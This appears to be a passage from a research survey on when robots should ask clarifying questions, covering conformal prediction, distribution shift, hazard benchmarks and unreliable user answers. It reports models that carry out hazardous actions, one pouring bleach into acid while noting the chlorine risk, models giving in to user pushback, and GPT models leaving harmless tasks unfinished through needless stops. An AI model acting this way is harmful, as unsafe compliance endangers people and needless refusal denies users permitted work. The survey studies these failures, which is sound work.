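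Using a more accurate model doesn't always lead to fewer questions. Without help, HERACLEs planned 89.7% of missions correctly with Llama 3 and 81.3% with Llama 2, yet it asked about twice as often with Llama 3. The number of questions depends on how clearly a model's scores separate right actions from wrong ones, as well as on how often the right action scores highest.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model to produce that separation. The training program recalculates the cut-off at regular intervals. If both the right action and a wrong one score above it, the program adds a penalty based on how far the highest-scoring wrong action exceeds the cut-off. If the right action scores well below the cut-off, the penalty nearly disappears, and training mainly raises that action's score. The researchers report substantially lower help rates than with ordinary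 fine-tuning. This training can reduce a model's uncertainty about how to carry out a clear instruction, but not about which of two cups a particular user means.

### Including the robot's movements

Yuan and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the predicted results of the arm's ten sampled movements, plus a "none of the above" option. They calibrated the system for an 85% target on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous.

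They also changed the scoring. Suppose the user wants a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten sampled movements would put it in the right-hand hole. A model that scores the results directly will strongly favor that hole. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean, and then calculate:

Score of an option = sum over possible meanings of (probability of the meaning × probability that the option fits it)

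If the model gives left and right equal probability, the right-hand hole and "none of the above" each score about 0.5, so the robot has reason to ask. Having the model reason step by step before scoring worked less well, and in some tests the robot asked about nearly every command.

KnowNo and this system also treat equally acceptable options differently. If either of two sodas would do, KnowNo calibrates on the one with the higher score, so the robot can often bring it without asking. Yuan and colleagues calibrate on the one with the lower score, so that both are likely to remain as options and the user can choose. Their guarantee is stricter, but it can require more questions.

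In the hardware test with a cup and two bins, the robot chose the right action in 90% of trials, above the target. That figure includes trials in which it correctly recognized that it needed help, and it completed only 75% of the tasks. In simulation and on a harder block-insertion task, the system fell slightly short of its target. The team attributes the shortfall to poor predictions of how objects behave in contact.

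### When conditions change after calibration

All of these guarantees assume that new commands and scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Suppose a robot fails on 2% of clear commands and 67% of ambiguous ones. If 80% of the calibration commands were clear, its overall error rate would be 15%, which is the target rate. But if a user gave it only ambiguous commands, it would fail about two times in three. To study this kind of change, Liang and colleagues added test sets with only clear commands, only ambiguous commands, and unfamiliar scenes.

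The possible damage depends on how far the distribution moves. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit in terms of the total variation distance, *d*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

Highest possible error rate = ε + (*N* / (*N* + 1)) × (2*d* − *d*²)

With 400 calibration cases and *d* = 0.1, a tolerated error rate of 15% could rise to 34%. If the cut-off stays fixed after calibration, the definition of *d* limits the rise to *d* itself, so the error rate can reach at most 25%. Only changes in the scores matter, so moving the robot to a new kitchen does no harm if the model scores the right options there much as it did in the old one.

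One way to adapt is to give more weight to the calibration cases most like the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When the subject matter changed after calibration, the weighted method included the right answer in the options it kept more reliably than the standard method. The test involved no robots, but KnowNo also has a language model answer multiple-choice questions, so it could have the same weakness.

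Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros tested CoFineLLM on physical robots, with tasks and surroundings that differed from those in calibration, and report that it remained robust. A good result after one change doesn't restore the guarantee for other changes. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the calibration cases in the user's own home, which would make them more like the commands the robot will receive. Labelling 400 single-step cases took Ren's team about an hour and a half.

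## Wrong objects and unsafe actions

KnowNo counts all wrong plans equally in its error limit, whether the robot brings the wrong soda or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A success rate is even less informative, because a robot can fail an episode without taking a wrong action.

### Wrong actions among the failures

In most experiments, the scoring program checks only whether the robot reached the user's goal. To count wrong actions, it would also have to check for each mistake the robot could have made, such as delivering the wrong cup.

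Four of the experiments described earlier give enough detail for an estimate.

| Experiment | What is counted | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, cluttered table | Wrong selections | 38 of 70 (54%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Chisari and colleagues, all conditions | Failures to locate the right object | 65 of 240 (27%) | 3 of 240 (1%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, ambiguous commands | Failed attempts of any kind | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
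| Huang and colleagues, searching a building | Stops at a look-alike | 159 of 500 (32%) | 145 of 500 (29%) |

The change in success does not always predict the change in wrong actions. In Yuan and colleagues' small test, failed attempts fell by twice as many percentage points as success rose. In Huang and colleagues' search task, stops at a look-alike fell by about half as much as success rose.

### Robots that act on any instruction

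In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what robots do when an instruction gives them nothing to carry out. They tested vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. These policies could not ask questions or refuse.

The team ran six trained policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on the stove. They tested each policy on every instruction from the same 200 starting layouts, and a program checked all ten goals after every step. The program could therefore distinguish a robot that completed the wrong task from one that touched something without completing a task, moved without touching anything, or stayed still.

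Every policy moved in every episode when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". The table shows how often they completed one of the ten tasks.

| Policy | Success with a real instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
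| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

"Do something" is an extremely ambiguous command because it fits all ten tasks, but each policy favored only one or two of them. The comparison robot of Chisari and colleagues similarly kept reaching for the familiar blue cup. A random guess among the possible targets may therefore be a poor model of a robot that acts without asking, since repeatedly choosing the same targets can make it wrong nearly every time for some users.

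The two GR00T policies followed real instructions well and usually switched tasks when the instruction named a different one. But when given impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese", they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. The usual success rate counts only the task assigned to the layout, so it would not capture most of this behavior. With an empty instruction, the team's own GR00T policy completed some task in 63% of episodes, but the assigned task in only 6.5%.

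Jang and colleagues also tried to make the policies hold still. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. A separate check worked better. It compared the movements a policy planned for the given instruction with those it planned for an empty one, and froze the arm if they were nearly the same. The check kept five of the six policies still in at least 96% of episodes without a real task, and wrongly stopped them on at most 5% of real instructions. It wrongly stopped the sixth, π0.5, on 22% of real instructions and failed to stop it in 34% of the "xxx" episodes.

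A robot could use the same check to trigger a question instead of freezing, though the team didn't test this. The check would probably not catch "bring the cup" in a room with five cups, because the word "cup" is enough to change the planned movement. The experiment also didn't measure harm, and its tasks were not meant to be hazardous.

### Planners that could ask but seldom did

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* gave models a photograph and an instruction and had them write a plan for a robot. The models could ask a clarifying question instead, which the benchmark counted as a correct way of declining to act. All 6,069 instructions called for a question or a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, declining to act on 39.0% of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, declined on 16.5%.

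The six models did worst on instructions that matched several objects in the photograph. On average, they held back on 2.6% of these, compared with 41.3% of instructions that named a missing object. The largest group of GPT 5.4's errors consisted of 964 plans in which the model picked one plausible target without asking. These are only potential wrong actions, since no robot carried out the plans and some of the guesses might have been right.

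The models may have seldom asked because their standard instructions did not present asking as an acceptable response. When the researchers added a policy on when to hold back, the rate for Gemini Robotics rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. GPT 5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. But the benchmark has no clear commands, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the improvement may have come with many unneeded questions.

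### Clear commands with a hidden hazard

An unambiguous command can still be dangerous. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six vision-language models on eleven tasks, each of which combined an ordinary instruction with a hazard elsewhere in the scene. In one task, the user asks the robot to make up a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. In another, the robot has to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box.

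The models faced each task in several forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. In the simulator, a model issued one command at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. It could speak to the operator at any point. In the hazardous version of each task, the only safe response was to decline and tell a person.

The unsafe-action rate was 14% in chat and 47% in the simulator. An episode counted as unsafe if the model chose or carried out the hazardous action at any point, even after first declining. The rise came from three open-weight models, which others can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every form of the test, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

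Being able to speak therefore didn't stop the open-weight models from acting. Before pouring bleach into acid, DeepSeek's model reasoned that this would release chlorine gas and decided to mention it in its final report. The GPT models sometimes stopped when they didn't need to. In harmless versions of the tasks, they left 20% and 28% of closed-loop episodes unfinished, partly because they asked where to pour a liquid and partly because robot commands failed.

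### Giving the robot a way to call for help

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *ResponsibleRobotBench*, compared robots with and without a "help" action. Their benchmark has 23 simulated manipulation tasks. Ten contain a hazard the robot can deal with, such as a power strip beside a plant that the robot has to water. Eight are similar tasks without the hazard, and five are requests the robot should refuse, such as cutting a battery with a knife. They tested five models, all from 2024, in 100 episodes per task.

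The command "Cut the banana" has only one meaning here, but someone's hand is in the way. When the robot calls for help, the simulator moves the hand without telling the robot anything about what the user wants. The help action is therefore not a clarifying question, and the benchmark tests whether a model will involve a person when it needs to, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous command.

The benchmark's safety score also differs from an unsafe-action rate because it records whether the scene is safe at the end. A power strip left beside the plant counts as unsafe even if the robot never waters anything. A closer measure is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task but leaves the scene unsafe, which equals the success rate minus the safe success rate. The table gives both kinds of completion without and with the help action, averaged over five electrical tasks and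 two tasks with a knife near a person's hand.

| Model | Electrical, safe | Electrical, unsafe | Near a hand, safe | Near a hand, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% → 63% | 5% → 8% | 0% → 88% | 94% → 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% → 45% | 27% → 26% | 0% → 44% | 94% → 50% |
| Qwen 7B | 16% → 37% | 21% → 18% | 0% → 7% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen 72B | 36% → 54% | 15% → 14% | 0% → 46% | 87% → 50% |
| InternVL 2.5 4B | 11% → 14% | 10% → 9% | 0% → 4% | 54% → 42% |

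In the electrical tasks, the help option raised safe completions by 3 to 21 percentage points, but unsafe completions changed by no more than 3 points in either direction. In the tasks near a person's hand, no model completed a task safely without the option, and three completed them unsafely in 87% to 94% of episodes. With the option, GPT-4o's unsafe completions fell from 94% to 6%.

Much of this improvement must have come from something other than the help itself. Qwen 7B made the largest gain in the electrical tasks, 21 points, without ever requesting help. GPT-4o mini requested help in about 13 of 700 episodes, and never while cutting fruit, where every episode ended unsafe. Since its average near a hand was 44%, it must have put the knife away safely in 88 of 100 episodes, almost all of them without help. When it had no option to request help, it never put the knife away safely. Zhang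 and colleagues point out that results differ between the two lists of actions even for models that rarely or never ask.

The team's cost score supports this reading:

Cost = 100 × (ordinary actions) + 10,000 × (help calls) + 10,000 if the robot does not complete the task safely

The option to call for help reduced the average cost of an electrical episode by 13.5% to 27.5%. Subtracting the failure penalties leaves a cost of 140 to 400 per episode, enough to account for at most about four help calls in 100 episodes. The published costs are only a rough guide, though, because GPT-4o's cost without the option equals its failure penalties, with nothing added for its own actions. Near a hand, GPT-4o's cost rose from 10,200 to 10,750 with the option, despite the large gain in safety, because each call for help adds as much cost as an unsafe episode.

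The fruit-cutting task shows more directly how calling for help can affect safety. GPT-4o recognized the danger to the person in all 100 episodes and called for help in 88, of which it completed 80 safely. In the other 12, it cut the fruit anyway, and all 12 ended unsafely. It also made 80 repeat calls, some after its own movements had failed. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B also recognized the danger in every episode but never called for help, and all their episodes ended unsafely.

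In other results from the benchmark, success and safety sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the watering can was easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini watered the plant in 100% of episodes instead of 64%, but the share it completed safely fell from 36% to zero. On four hazardous tasks, instructions that stressed avoiding risk raised the share of GPT-4o's episodes that ended safely from 66% to 73%, but lowered the share it completed safely from 59% to 21%. The same kind of instruction raised Qwen 7B's safe completions from 19% to 47%. The team also demonstrated two physical robot arms moving a power strip before watering a plant, but reported no success rates.

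### Hazards that a question leaves in place

A robot that doesn't notice a hazard has no reason to ask about it. In Alt's closed-loop tests, the model flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of unsafe episodes, did not mention it in 32%, and mentioned it without treating it as a hazard in the rest. A rule to stop and ask whenever the model flagged a hazard would therefore have missed about 45% of those episodes. That share is approximate because some models reveal little of their reasoning.

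Even if the robot speaks up, the user may tell it to go ahead. When a model declined a hazardous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding information about the hazard. In the closed-loop tests, the models then gave in during 22% of the episodes where they had first declined, compared with 10% in chat. In most of these cases they gave in after the first reply, which only offered reassurance, for example that the culture only had to stay cold until morning.

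Across all forms of the test, 41% of unsafe episodes happened after the model had first declined. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 closed-loop episodes, but complied after pushback in another 54. The GPT models never complied after pushback, in 1,131 episodes that included it. These figures show the risk of letting a user's confirmation decide whether an action is safe. They don't measure how often people would confirm a dangerous choice, because a real operator might reconsider after hearing about the danger and the script could not.

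A command can be both ambiguous and unsafe. If a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and one of the two bowls is metal, a robot that asks "the metal one or the plastic one?" has detected the ambiguity but offered a dangerous option. A user who doesn't think about the metal may choose it.

### Questions about immoral commands

A question can also suggest that the robot is willing to do what it asks about. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, had 60 people read about a robot with two important laboratory computers in front of it. One group imagined telling it to "destroy the computer", and the robot asked whether to destroy the one on the left or the right. The other group read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Both groups rated, before and after the exchange, whether destroying a computer would be morally permissible and whether the robot would think so.

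Both ratings rose more in the group that read about destroying a computer. The evidence was stronger for the robot's supposed view (Bayes factor of about 9,400) than for the participants' own view (107). A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) repeated the experiment with 58 participants and videos of a real robot, Pepper. This time the command was to knock over a computer. Both ratings again rose more than in the "inspect" group, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. But the two groups heard different commands as well as different questions. They acknowledge that the person's request, or hearing the idea again, could have made the act seem more acceptable.

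Their follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), helps answer this objection because all 80 participants heard the same request. They watched videos in which a man alone in an office asked a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. In one video the robot asked whether he meant the green or the red box, and in the other it said it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. Participants who saw the robot ask the question thought it was more willing to treat the theft as permissible (Bayes factor of about 12,900). They also rated the theft as more permissible themselves, though the evidence for this was much weaker (Bayes factor of 18.7).

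The request can't explain that difference, but the refusal might, because in it the robot said that stealing was forbidden. That statement could have lowered the ratings in that group even if the question didn't raise them in the other. A third video in which the robot said nothing would have separated the two effects. All three experiments measured opinions immediately after a short text or video, so they don't show whether a robot's question would change how people behave.

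Jackson and Williams produced the refusal with a program that checks each possible meaning of a command before the robot replies. It simulates the action each meaning calls for and removes the meanings whose actions are forbidden or impossible. If several meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If none remains, it explains why it can't comply. With the two bowls, a robot using such a program would never offer the metal one, provided someone had listed putting metal in a microwave as forbidden.

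If exactly one meaning remains, the robot states its assumption and acts without waiting for an answer. For example, if a user says "get the vase" and the robot isn't allowed to touch the fragile one, it says it assumes the user means the plastic vase and fetches that. This avoids a question, but the robot could still bring the wrong object if the user meant a third vase that it hadn't seen. The paper suggests waiting for confirmation when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

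## When the answers are wrong or hard to give

A robot that asks a question relies on the user to answer it correctly. In most experiments, a sensible question got a true answer. Real users mishear, forget what their cup looks like, or ask for "the blue one" when it looks green on camera, so a test with perfect answers will usually overstate how much a robot gains by asking.

### Who answers

A program that looks up the target gives the most reliable answers, but those answers may include information that no user would have. In *CAVEN* (2023), a simulated agent navigates toward a sound, and a program says yes or no to the direction it proposes. In one variant, the program gives the agent the correct next action instead. In *Just Ask* (2019), where agents follow route instructions, the simulated helper returns the next step on the shortest path. A person who wants a cup may not know which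 room it is in. An agent that is told the next step can succeed more often without understanding the command any better.

A language model playing the user can reply in ordinary sentences, but its instructions usually contain the right answer. Ramrakhya and colleagues limited how much the model could reveal by allowing only yes-or-no answers, which were always correct. The simulated user of Mi and colleagues replies freely and is given a record of everything the robot has done and observed. Its profile limits its requests to objects in the scene, so it never requests something unavailable, such as a cup that is in the dishwasher. The team checked 50 of its answers and found 47 good, two too vague and one wrong.

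Free replies can also reveal more than the robot asked for. A long reply that mentions color, material and surroundings may immediately identify one cup out of five. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people, and that models playing a character reveal things the character should not know. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 people in a cooking simulator. The two groups' remarks were about equally long, but the simulated users spoke to the assistant much more often.

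People also cause a larger share of the failures than simulated users do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of software agents, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. The samples are small, so the true difference could be from a few percentage points to about 40.

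In experiments by Taioli and colleagues and by Mi and colleagues, robots succeeded about as often with people as with simulated users. Across the two experiments, they succeeded in 44 of 90 episodes with people and 46 with simulated users. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so these tests rule out only a large difference.

Taioli and colleagues also made the questions unusually easy to answer. Their volunteers had technical backgrounds, could look at a picture of the target throughout, and were told to answer truthfully. The test therefore shows that the robot could handle the way people phrase their answers. It provides little evidence about users who have to remember the object, and none about users who change their minds after answering.

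### How errors add up

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, counting an answer as right only if the robot also understands it. If the robot asks one yes-or-no question to choose between two objects and follows the answer, it picks the right object with probability *a*. If it needs *k* answers in a row, and errors are independent, one false answer is enough to eliminate the target:

Chance of choosing the right object = *a*^*k*

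Three answers at 90% accuracy leave 0.9³, or 73%. The table assumes that each question splits the remaining objects in half.

| Accuracy of each answer | 2 objects, 1 question | 4 objects, 2 questions | 8 objects, 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Guess without asking | 50% | 25% | 13% |

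Asking still beats guessing in every row. When answers are 90% accurate, asking raises the robot's chance of choosing the right object by 60 percentage points with eight objects and 40 points with two. But perfect answers would raise it by 87.5 points with eight objects, so the errors remove almost a third of the benefit, compared with a fifth with two objects.

Repeating a question can help if the errors are accidental, such as when a user mishears once and may well answer correctly the next time. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, asking three times and following the majority raises accuracy to 97%. Repetition is less useful when a user misremembers the color of the cup, because they will probably give the same false answer all three times.

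An "I don't know" does less harm than a wrong answer, because the robot can tell that it has learned nothing. Suppose a robot asks which of two cups the user wants, and the user answers correctly 80% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know". If the robot guesses after those replies, it is right 90% of the time overall, the same as with a user who always answers but is wrong 10% of the time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who replied "I don't remember exactly" at rates from 20% to 90%, but for text questions rather than a robot.

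### When to keep the first guess

A robot often has some reason to prefer one object before it asks. Suppose it thinks that the red cup is the target with probability *p*, the only alternative is the blue cup, and the user says "the blue one". By Bayes' rule:

Chance that the red cup is still right = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This is more than one half whenever *p* is greater than *a*. The robot should therefore ignore the answer if its own guess is more reliable than the user's answer. With *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7, the red cup still has a 63% chance of being right. A robot that always followed the answer would be right 70% of the time, compared with 80% if it had never asked.

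A single answer is useless in this case because the robot would bring the red cup whatever the user said. Two independent answers can help a little. If the robot switches to the blue cup only when both answers favor it, it is right 82.6% of the time, a gain of 2.6 points.

When there are more than two objects, a "no" is weaker evidence for any one alternative. Suppose a robot gives one cup a 60% chance of being the one the user wants and four others 10% each, and asks about the first. If a user who is right 80% of the time says no, the first cup is still the most likely, at 27%, compared with 18% for each of the others. The robot shouldn't act on these odds, but it has good reason to ask again.

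The harm done by each kind of mistake matters too. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, give a rule for choosing between accepting and rejecting something a user says:

Accept if the chance that it is true > (harm of accepting a falsehood) / (harm of accepting a falsehood + harm of rejecting a truth)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If accepting a falsehood is nine times as bad, it rises to 90%.

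All of this requires the robot to estimate how reliable the user is, and some robots assume that users are almost always right. Yang and colleagues' planner assumes that people answer truthfully 99% of the time. *INVIGORATE* (2021), a system for finding and grasping objects in clutter, uses an error constant of 0.01, so a "yes" makes that object practically the only candidate. Ren and colleagues' statistical guarantee goes further and counts every answered question as a correct action.

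A robot that overestimates how often users answer correctly can abandon a good guess. If it is 95% sure the user wants the red cup, but the user says blue, a robot that assumes 99% accuracy lowers the probability of red to 16% and switches. If the user is right only 80% of the time, the probability of red is still 83%, and the robot should have kept its guess.

### Simulated helpers that make mistakes

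The most systematic test of unreliable answers comes from *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which simulated a drone that had ten minutes to catch a moving target in an area of one square kilometer. The drone could ask a helper questions such as whether the target was north of the farm. These questions were about the target's location rather than the meaning of a command, but the drone still had to decide how far to trust the replies.

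The drone caught the target in 82% of 250 trials when a helper answered 90% of its questions and was right 90% of the time, compared with 63% without a helper.

Burks and colleagues then set the helper's accuracy to 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. They separately set the accuracy that the drone assumed to one of the same five values, and ran 50 trials for each of the 25 pairings. A helper who was right half the time did not produce significantly more captures than no helper. A helper who was right only 30% of the time could be useful, because a drone that assumes most answers are false can treat each answer as evidence for the opposite.

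A mistaken assumption about the helper had no clear effect overall. Drones that underestimated their helper did slightly better on average than those that overestimated it, and no simulated helper made the drone do significantly worse than it did alone. But with 50 trials per pairing, the margin of error for the difference between two pairings is about 18 points, so a mistaken assumption could have done considerable harm in some pairings without producing a statistically significant difference.

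The drone can also recover from a false answer more easily than a household robot can. After each reply it keeps flying and looking, and its own sensor is 98% accurate. A household robot wrongly told to bring the blue cup may get no further evidence until the user complains.

Real helpers were less attentive than the simulated ones. In a second experiment, 36 people watched camera feeds and helped the drone in three ways, with up to 15 minutes for each search. The drone caught the target in 77.8% of searches when they could only answer its questions, 88.9% when they could only volunteer information, and 97.2% when they could do both. The drone alone succeeded in 47.5% of 40 runs. (The paper's table gives 45.5%, which is impossible with that number of runs.) The helpers could also mark landmarks on the drone's map in all three versions, so the gain did not come from their answers alone.

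On average, people answered only 57% of the drone's questions, and some said they had trouble noticing the questions. How often people answered had no clear relation to how quickly the drone caught the target, but the drone tended to catch it faster for people who answered more accurately. One person knowingly gave a false report to lure the drone away from a town it kept returning to. In another search, a wrong report was close enough to the truth to send the drone in the right direction, and its follow-up questions then helped it catch the target.

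*Just Ask* also made its simulated helper err with a set probability. The wrong directions tended to be close to the right one, on the assumption that people make small errors more often than large ones. As errors became more common, one agent's success rate fell linearly. Another kept its success rate but asked more questions, which a user would have had to answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested how robots handle false information during household tasks in a text-based simulator. A simulated user volunteers corrections, such as saying that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, and half of them are false. The robot can accept the correction, reject it, check the cabinet or ask the user about it. In 340 scenarios where the user's replies were sometimes missing or wrong, a robot that assumed perfect replies made the wrong decision about the correction 7.6% of the time, while a robot given the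 replies' actual reliability made no wrong decisions.

That robot avoided errors mainly by looking instead of asking. Its first response was to check the location in 306 scenarios and to ask the user in only 10. A robot can't find out which of two cups a person prefers by looking, although it can notice that there is no blue cup when the user asks for one. Every robot in the experiment completed every task, because one that looked in the wrong cabinet kept searching. The success rate would therefore not have revealed any harm from false information.

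Outside robotics, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) found that agents operating websites scored 0.14 in runs where the simulated user's answer conflicted with the task and 0.29 in other runs.

### True answers that the robot misunderstands

A true answer doesn't always help the robot. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested this with a simulated arm that had already failed at a task and could ask why. Asking about a failure differs from asking what a command means, but in both cases the robot has to match the reply to one of several options. A scripted answerer named the true cause 80% of the time, gave a vague reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time.

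Of the 85 replies that named a cause, 80 (94%) were right. By Pathak and Krishna's formula, if asking took no time or effort, a robot should therefore ask unless its own diagnosis was right more than 94% of the time. None of the models they tested came close to that. They report results after asking for four models. Using camera images alone, these four did no better than if they had always named the most common cause. After asking, they chose the right cause in 70% to 81% of cases.

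These replies used the same words as the robot's list of options. When Pathak and Krishna reworded them as a person might say them, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 53.8% for one model and from 77.1% to 48.0% for another, but changed little for the other two. For example, a model mistakenly concluded from the remark "only half of it is visible" that the robot had the wrong name for the object. A robot tested only with replies in its own vocabulary may therefore do much worse with a real user, even if the user's answers are always correct.

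### Questions that are easier to answer

A robot can also reduce errors by choosing questions that people find easy. Kwon and colleagues found that people answered yes-or-no questions faster than open-ended ones. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) studied which attribute to ask about.

Their system lists the color, size, shape, text, material and illustrations of each candidate object. It then calculates how much an answer about each attribute would reduce its uncertainty:

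Information gain = uncertainty before the question − expected uncertainty after the answer

With four equally likely cups, the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every cup has a different color, a correct answer about color removes both bits. If two cups are large and two are small, a correct answer about size removes one bit. If all four are ceramic, an answer about material removes no uncertainty.

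When two attributes tie, the system asks about the one that people remember better. The researchers determined this by surveying 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books and drinks, color for cups, and shape for stuffed toys. Size ranked last in every category.

The researchers collected 120 scenes on a university campus and had crowd workers answer questions from three methods, all using the same vision-language model. The model then had to find the right object from the answer. The workers also ranked the three questions by how easy they were, with 1 as the easiest.

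| How the question was chosen | Right object | Average ease rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with ties broken by memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| Model asks freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picks one attribute to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |

People found questions easier to answer when the model picked a single attribute to ask about than when it asked freely, but their answers led to the right object less often. Terashima and colleagues explain that the model sometimes picked attributes that did not distinguish the candidate objects well.

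The results also don't show how much the memorability ranking helped. It only breaks ties, and neither of the other methods used information gain. A version that broke ties at random would have separated the ranking's effect from that of information gain.

The test was also easier than a real conversation in some ways. The researchers used only scenes in which one well-chosen question could identify the target, and they left out objects that the model had failed to detect. The workers could see the scene while answering, whereas a person calling from another room would have to remember it. Even so, the best method failed 11.5% of the time. If a command required three questions and each failed independently at that rate, the robot would find the right object 69% of the time.

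## How many test commands are ambiguous

Terashima and colleagues tested only scenes in which the robot needed to ask a question. A household robot will also receive many clear commands, for which an answer can do little to improve its choice. The average benefit of asking therefore depends on how many of the test commands are ambiguous.

Let *s* be the ambiguity share, and let the gain be the asking robot's success rate minus the silent robot's:

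Overall gain = *s* × (gain on ambiguous commands) + (1 − *s*) × (gain on clear commands)

The gain on clear commands is negative if unneeded questions cause failures.

Ramrakhya and colleagues measured a gain of 56 points in Ask-to-Act, where nearly every command was ambiguous. If only one command in ten were ambiguous and both robots did equally well on the clear ones, the gain would be 5.6 points. If unneeded questions also lowered success on clear commands by 2 points, the gain would be 3.8 points (5.6 − 1.8). The table applies the formula to other cases.

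| Ambiguity share | No loss on clear commands | 2-point loss | 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 50% | 28 | 27 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

With a 5-point loss, asking lowers the overall success rate once fewer than about 8% of commands are ambiguous (5/61).

Hatori and colleagues' photograph test shows the same dilution in real data. Clarification raised their program's accuracy by about 22 points on the 21% of instructions it classified as ambiguous, but by only 4.7 points overall. The program was already right on 94.9% of the instructions it classified as clear. The right object was among its candidates for 90.9% of the ambiguous instructions, so even if the answers had always identified that object, the overall gain would have been only 5.7 points.

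### Ambiguous and clear scenes on one robot arm

*PROGrasp* reports ambiguous and clear scenes separately for a physical robot, with and without questions. The user states a need, such as "I am thirsty", and the robot has to work out which object to hand over. It repeats four steps three times:

1. **Find candidates.** A vision-and-language model marks the objects that might meet the need.
2. **Ask.** A second model asks about one of them, for example "Should I get a banana?"
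3. **Listen.** The person answers in their own words.
4. **Score.** The program scores every candidate found so far.

The score combines two probabilities:

Score = (probability of this answer if the object were the target)^0.9 × (probability of the object given the image and dialogue)^0.1

The robot then tries to pick up the object with the highest score.

The researchers recreated 100 photographed scenes in front of a Kinova arm with a two-fingered gripper. In 60 of them, the robot had to choose between objects that fit the user's opening remark, while the other 40 required no such choice. The SilentGrasp robot used the same trained vision model but could not ask questions. A third robot, LiteralGrasp, asked questions but left out the first probability in the score. A person judged whether each robot had located the target and whether it had picked it up.

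| Scenes and result | SilentGrasp | LiteralGrasp | PROGrasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, target located | 42% | 77% | 80% |
| Ambiguous, target picked up | 30% | 47% | 53% |
| Clear, target located | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Clear, target picked up | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| All scenes, target located | 56% | 82% | 84% |
| All scenes, target picked up | 33% | 46% | 50% |

Asking raised the pickup rate by 23 percentage points in ambiguous scenes and 7.5 points in clear ones. It raised the rate of locating the target by 38 and 12.5 points, but the gripper often missed or dropped awkwardly shaped objects. PROGrasp picked up two thirds of the targets it located in ambiguous scenes and half of those it located in clear scenes.

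PROGrasp asked three questions in every scene, and it did better even in clear scenes, where the questions should have been unnecessary. It failed to locate the target in four of the 40 clear scenes, compared with nine for the robot that asked no questions. A vision model can misinterpret a remark that is clear to a person, and the answers evidently corrected some recognition errors.

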